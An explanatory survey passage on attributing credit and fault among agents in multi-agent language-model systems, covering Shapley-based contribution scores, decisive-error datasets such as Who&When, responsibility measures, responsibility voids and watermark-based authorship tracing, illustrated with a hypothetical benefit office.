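Lu and colleagues then replaced the model used for the specialists, the triage agent and the reviewer that records reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The specialists' effect on ethics therefore came from the model used in that role rather than from having specialists.

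These figures are less certain than those from the four benchmarks. The accuracy test used 100 questions, so a change of 0.01 represents one question, and some of the ranking could easily be due to chance. The larger changes in ethics are better evidence that different agents can be responsible for different qualities of a system.

### Scoring the run that took place

Jiang and colleagues object to running altered versions of a system because the remaining agents read different messages and may write different things. Their alternative, semantic cooperative games, divides the credit using the transcript of a single run:

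1. A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, gives points to particular statements in the output.
2. A language model traces each of those statements back to the earlier statements it came from, and records which agent made each step.
3. The method finds the smallest sets of agents whose steps are enough to support each statement.
4. It divides the points among those agents using the Shapley formula.

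In one example, four medical agents produce a diagnosis worth 10 points and a prescription worth 20. The transcript shows that agents A and B together can reach the diagnosis, and so can C alone. C adds the 10 points unless A and B both come before it, which happens in a third of the possible orders of the agents. C therefore gets 6.67 points for the diagnosis, and A and B get 1.67 each. The prescription depends on steps by A, B and D, so each of them gets 6.67 of its 20 points.

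Jiang and colleagues prove that these values equal the ordinary Shapley values if the score depends only on which agents take part, the transcript shows every relevant step, and neither the order of the steps nor later text that hides earlier text affects the result. They tested the method on 50 medical cases with three agents that worked separately, a design chosen to satisfy those assumptions. The method's rankings correlated at 0.814 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out, and it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation. With four agents, the correlation fell to 0.665.

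The method depends on a language model tracing the steps correctly. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of the links by removing the earlier statements and having the same agent write again. In 149 cases, the later statement disappeared or became much rarer, as expected if the link was correct. But different models can trace the same run very differently. One pair of models shared only about 6% of their links, although their rankings of the agents still had a correlation of 0.83.

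In workflows where agents passed work to one another, Jiang and colleagues also made each agent introduce errors. Errors from high-scoring agents usually did the most damage. But in one system, the last agent scored very low because it only merged and formatted what the others had written, even though its errors could make the whole system fail.

A router is an even clearer case, because it may write nothing. In the mathematics and law example, this method would give A 0.45, B 0.40 and R 0. The router's share of the same 85% can therefore be half, a tenth or zero.

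### What the methods hold fixed

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | One agent disappears, and the others may respond differently | The other agents' models, instructions and tools |
| Imagined removal | Nothing in the system, since a judge predicts the result | The transcript |
| Model replacement | The model in one role | The role's instructions, tools and connections |
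| Prompt optimization | The instructions in one role | The role's model, tools and connections |
| Retention | One agent's answer, redrawn from those it would normally give | The agent itself and the answers of agents working alongside it |
| Semantic cooperative games | Nothing | The transcript |

None of these methods measures an agent's disposition, which includes how it would respond to inputs it never receives. If a query fails when its agent is absent, A's success rate on law queries doesn't affect any score in the example, because R never sends A any. If the other agents fill in for an absent one, A's success rate on law queries does count, but A and B get the same Shapley value of 0.383 even though one is much better at mathematics and the other at law.

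An agent's contribution can also change while the agent stays the same. If 80% of the queries concerned mathematics instead of 50%, A's leave-one-out score under the first convention would rise from 0.45 to 0.72. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and succeed equally often, even if a particular agent's answers affect the result in only one system. Suppose A and B each answer "yes" or "no" at random, and the correct answer is always "yes". A system that returns A's answer and a system that returns B's are both right half the time, but A contributes only to the first.

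Model replacement comes closest to comparing dispositions, because it tries two models in the same role. But it compares them only on inputs that reach the role, and a difference in their answers counts only if it changes the system's score. Retention compares an agent's answer with the agent's own average, so an agent that always gives the same answer would score zero, however good the answer. Semantic cooperative games use one run, so they have only one sample of each agent's behavior on the inputs it received.

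To learn A's disposition, a developer would have to test A on both subjects, even if the router never sends it a law query. The developer could then calculate every contribution score in the example from the success rates of A and B, the mix of queries, the router's rule and a convention for what happens when an agent is absent. The developer couldn't calculate the success rates from the scores, because agents with quite different success rates can have the same scores.

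## Finding the agent at fault, and failures without one

To find the agent at fault for a single failure, such as an applicant being wrongly refused, an investigator has to judge what would have happened if an agent had answered differently. Contribution scores don't explain individual failures.

Suppose the office's agents work in a chain. A reads the payslips and reports the applicant's income, B compares that figure with the limit, and C writes the letter. A mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one, so it reports an income about four times too high. B finds the income above the limit, and C writes a refusal, misspelling the applicant's name. A and C both made mistakes, but correcting the spelling would not have changed the decision.

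### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a definition. Let τ be a run of the system, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that one agent made at one step and replace it with a correct action. Keep the earlier steps as they were, let the later steps adjust, and call the result τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

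Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the agent at fault is the one that made the earliest error. In the office's chain, that agent is A.

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to label Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each for a particular question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents can browse the web and read files. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and recorded the agent at fault, the step and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labeling took about 84 hours of work. The experts worked from the logs, so the labels are based on their predictions of what a correction would have achieved.

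The next question was whether a language model could find the same agents and steps. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

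The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. The step-by-step method was best at naming the step, with 14.2%, when random guessing would have scored about 12%. Both results are for GPT-4o, averaged over the two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

Results have improved since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each log into a graph that links steps to later ones that reused their work. The model then starts near the visible failure and follows the links backwards, checking each one against the log. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model isn't given the correct answer to the task.

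| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.10 | 19.06 | 12.00 | 4.16 |
| All-at-once, GPT-4o | 51.12 | 13.53 | 53.44 | 3.51 |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o | 26.02 | 15.31 | 32.75 | 8.77 |
| All-at-once, Claude Opus 5 | 67.20 | 46.40 | 50.00 | 22.41 |
| Step-by-step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.40 | 42.40 | 58.62 | 25.86 |
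| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.20 | 55.20 | 63.79 | 29.31 |

Most of the improvement on the generated systems came from the newer model. With the all-at-once method, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 raised step accuracy by about 33 points, and the influence graph added another 9. Magentic-One remains difficult, partly because its logs have up to 130 steps, while those of the generated systems have at most 10. The graph found the labeled step in 17 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. As of August 2026, the highest agent accuracy on these runs was 72.41%, from an earlier graph-based method called CHIEF.

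Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined over many runs. All three 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to repair, but it wouldn't help an applicant who wants to know what went wrong with her own claim.

### High scores without finding the fault

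Newer datasets avoid the experts' guesswork by creating the failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. The label is the injected error, so the researchers know it caused the failure.

This construction leaves out some kinds of failure. If A, B and C all vote correctly and a researcher makes A vote wrongly, the majority is still correct, so the run doesn't enter the dataset. A single injection also can't create a failure in which several agents make the same mistake independently.

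Injected errors may be easy to find from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It didn't compare steps, so it couldn't detect, for example, that an agent claimed to have a book that an earlier step had failed to find. It still identified the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, identified it in 58.8%.

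In 310 of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the faulty step, as a side effect of the injection. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the labels, and both reached at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4. The fine-tuned models had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped.

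The choice of score can also make a poor method look good. In Aegis, another dataset, the task is to identify all the faulty agents. With partial credit, a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Several defensible answers

Experts can disagree about who is at fault, so a low score may not mean that the model is wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to read 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

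In and colleagues attribute this to different views of how the agents should have proceeded. One expert may blame the agent that began by writing code, thinking that an agent should have searched the web first. Another may accept starting with code and blame a later step. In and colleagues conclude that several attributions can be valid at once, and that scoring against datasets with one label per run counts reasonable answers as mistakes.

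Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for one decisive error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement when three annotators each chose the earliest mistake responsible for a failure. Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.91 for 400 runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for 86 software-engineering runs averaging 120 steps. Experts therefore seem able to agree on one responsible mistake in fairly short runs when asked for one, but less so in long runs.

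The answer also depends on the instructions given to annotators. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked its annotators for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose C has to check A's figure against the payslips before writing the letter, but overlooks the error. Correcting A's figure would have saved the claim, so A made the earliest decisive error. But C could still have saved the claim, so failure became inevitable only when C missed the error. Two annotators who agree on what happened could still name different agents if they follow different definitions.

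### Votes that no single correction would change

Majority votes are another problem for the definition of a decisive error. Suppose an applicant is eligible, but A, B and C each read her file separately and answer "no" on r, so the office refuses her by majority vote. If A alone had answered correctly, the office would still have refused her by two votes to one. The same is true of B and of C, so none of the three mistakes is decisive.

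If only B and C had been wrong, correcting either one would have produced the right verdict, so both mistakes would have been decisive. By this definition, B is at fault when one other agent shares its mistake but not when both others do.

One could try to avoid this result by adjusting later steps "to ensure correctness", as Zhang and colleagues do. If A's vote comes first in the log, and correcting it also allows us to correct the votes of B and C, then A's mistake is decisive. But when the agents vote separately, their order in the log is arbitrary, so A would be blamed only because its vote was logged first. Blaming A would be reasonable if B and C had read its vote and copied it, because correcting A's vote would then have changed all three.

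Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that handles such cases. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own action decisive. If no set of changes would do so, the degree is 0. In the unanimous vote, we first have to change one other vote, say C's. The vote is then two to one, and A's vote becomes decisive. So k is 1, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for B and C.

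| Mistaken votes | Changes needed first (k) | Responsibility of each mistaken voter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 of 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 of 11 | 5 | 1/6 |

The measure gives every agent in the unanimous vote some responsibility, whereas the test for decisive errors gives them none. An engineer can also use it to work out how many agents need correcting, since a degree of 1/2 means that correcting one agent will not change the verdict but correcting two will.

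Unlike Shapley values, the degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. Three agents at 1/2 add up to 1.5, and two agents at 1 add up to 2. B's responsibility still falls from 1 to 1/2 when A also makes the mistake. Someone who thinks B's error is equally bad in both cases needs a standard based only on how B read the file.

The number k also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose A, B and C run on the same model and all misread irregular earnings because of the same flaw in it. If changing one agent's vote counts as one change, each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But one repair to the model would correct all three votes, so if that repair counts as one change, the flaw is decisive and its degree of responsibility is 1. Language models often share errors, so an engineer should check for a common cause before repairing the agents one at a time.

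Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. They define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. If a human caseworker reasonably thinks there is a 10% chance her vote will be decisive and a 90% chance it will make no difference in any circumstances, her degree of blame is 0.1. It is less clear how to apply this definition to B, because it requires an account of what B considered possible.

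### Failures that lie in the procedure

Some failures come from the rules that connect the agents. Suppose agent A's instructions cover only wages, and agent B's cover self-employment. The router sends a self-employed applicant's file to A, which follows its instructions, finds no payslips and refuses a valid claim that B would have granted.

If the router is a language model and its choice appears in the log, the routing is the earliest decisive error. If the router is a fixed rule that leaves no log entry, an investigator sees only A's wrong answer. The investigator may then rewrite A's instructions, even though A handles wages correctly and the next self-employed applicant should still go to B.

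Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, manually sorted the failures of three existing systems by type. In AutoGen-Code, a system that writes programs, 17.24% of failures were labelled "round limitation", which suggests that the system reached its limit on the number of rounds before finishing. An investigator would have to examine each case to decide whether the limit was too low or the agents wasted their rounds. When the *EAGER* software traces a problem to one agent, that agent reconsiders its reasoning, but when it detects only that the whole run has gone wrong, the system reconsiders how the agents work together.

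A run may also fail through no fault of its agents. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and set aside 12 because the agents' behavior had not caused the failure.

Attribution is hardest when every agent follows its instructions but the combination fails. Topic routing, where B decides residence, C decides income and a short program derives eligibility, can grant a claim that both agents would refuse. If the applicant is ineligible, at least one of the two answers must be false, because eligibility follows from them by law. A search for decisive errors would therefore identify an agent, even though that agent may have done nothing wrong.

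Suppose the office tells its specialists to answer "yes" whenever the evidence makes "yes" more likely than not. In one file, the evidence makes it 70% likely that the applicant meets the residence condition and, independently, 70% likely that their income is below the limit. B and C both correctly answer "yes", and the program grants the claim. But the probability that the applicant meets both conditions is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so either specialist should answer "no" if asked directly whether the applicant is eligible.

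Over 100 such files, the office would wrongly grant about 51 claims. Each of those claims involves at least one false answer, but no agent misread the evidence or broke its instructions. To fix this, the office could have the specialists report probabilities and the program multiply them. It could also raise the standard for each answer to about 71%, since two conditions that are each at least that likely are together more likely than not. Either change to the procedure would work without improving the specialists' ability to read evidence.

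### Responsibility voids

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied the human version of this problem in *Responsibility Voids* (2011). A responsibility void is a committee decision for which no member can individually be held morally responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they set out three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome:

- The person is capable of acting as a moral agent.
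- The person's action was a cause of the outcome.
- The person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being a cause of it.

Their test for causes is weaker than the test for decisive errors. An action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the outcome. When A, B and C all vote "no", the votes of A and B are enough for a refusal, and A's vote is necessary within that pair. A's vote is therefore a cause, and so are B's and C's by the same reasoning. Three people on a committee who voted this way would still be responsible for the refusal, even though changing any one vote would not have changed the outcome.

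The speciali​sts in the 70% example are causes too. If B and C were people, a void could still arise, because each could have avoided contributing to the wrongful payment only by ignoring their instructions. It is debatable whether that counts as a reasonable opportunity. If B could see only the residence documents, it had no information showing that its answer would help grant an invalid claim. This excuse is weaker if B could see the whole file and had a way to report the problem.

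For language models, the condition about moral agency may be enough to rule out moral responsibility. If no current model is a moral agent, no component of the benefit system is ever morally responsible, and every failure is a void as far as the components are concerned. It still makes sense to look for the agent at fault, as a mechanic looks for a faulty part.

One reply is that responsibility passes to whoever designed the procedure. This is convincing in the 70% example, because the developer chose to turn each specialist's probability into a "yes" or "no" and combine the results. A developer who knows basic probability could have foreseen the problem, and better options were available. The same goes for an office that knowingly sends self-employed applicants to an agent without the right instructions.

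The reply is weaker when every available procedure has some drawback, as List and Pettit's theorem implies for linked questions. The developer can be responsible for choosing badly among those procedures, but one bad result does not prove that the choice was bad.

There may also be no designer who is clearly responsible. One team may have written the router and another A's instructions, while a manager at the office decided which claims the system handles. The router's team assumed that A covered self-employment, A's team assumed that A would receive only wage earners, and the manager relied on both. Each assumption may have been reasonable. Unless somebody had the job of checking that the assumptions fitted together, it is unclear who should have done it.

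### Records of who did what

Investigators can do more when the system records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The annotators of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* worked from traces of this kind. In the benefit office, for instance, a record of inputs would show that C never received the payslips and so could not have checked A's figure.

Developers can also build the system so that mistakes are easier to locate. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works through the task with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. In the traceable version, each agent passes on its work in a fixed format, and the system saves every answer. A simple rule then assigns the fault for each wrong output on multiple-choice questions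 with known answers.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | Critic |
| wrong | right | wrong | Critic |
| right | wrong | wrong | Executor |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Planner |

The last row resembles the unanimous vote. The rule names the planner because its mistake came first, but it doesn't test whether the other two agents would have been right given a correct answer. The critic could have rescued the run in every row by answering correctly. To find out whether the planner's mistake was decisive, the office would have to correct it and rerun the other two agents.

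The records show where mistakes begin and how often later agents fix them. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o had an error rate of 40.49% as planner, compared with 7.35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As executor, Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.01% and changed correct answers to wrong ones 0.25% of the time.

Structured handoffs also raised the chains' accuracy. Across eight combinations of models, the average gain was about 17 points on programming questions, 4 on exam questions and 2 on logic questions, though a few combinations did slightly worse. These gains probably come from the format in which agents receive one another's work, since recording an answer doesn't in itself improve it. Barrak estimates that the traceable chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to about ten times as long. The blame rule also needs the correct answer to every question, which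 an office rarely has when it decides a claim.

Sometimes the final text is the only record left, as when somebody copies a report into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to identify which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys measures how well each stretch of text matches each key, and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

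In a simplified version, B's key marks half of the possible words at each position as favored, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. B picks a favored word 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a 100-word passage by B, about 60 words match B's key and about 50 match A's, which is usually enough to tell the two agents apart. In a 20-word sentence, the expected counts are 12 and 10, and chance can easily hide the difference. The method works better for long contributions than for short ones.

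In tests with four to six agents, the method of Nian and colleagues assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that inferred authorship from the text alone always scored below 33%. The keys did not noticeably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school-level word problems. But the method requires every agent to cooperate while writing, and heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal. Nian and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

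They also tested whether recovering authorship helps to find the agent at fault. Removing the agents' names from the Who&When logs reduced the all-at-once method's agent accuracy from about 54% to 4%, and using the keys to recover the names raised it to 24%. Even with every name intact, the method picked the wrong agent almost half the time, so knowing who wrote each message was not enough to identify the agent at fault.

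In the office's chain, C wrote every word of the refusal letter, so a perfect record of the letter's authorship would list only C. But the mistake was A's misreading of the payslips, which reached the letter only as B's finding that the income was too high. A program that counts votes and a router that forwards files write no text, so a keyed signal in the letter can't reveal that either was at fault.
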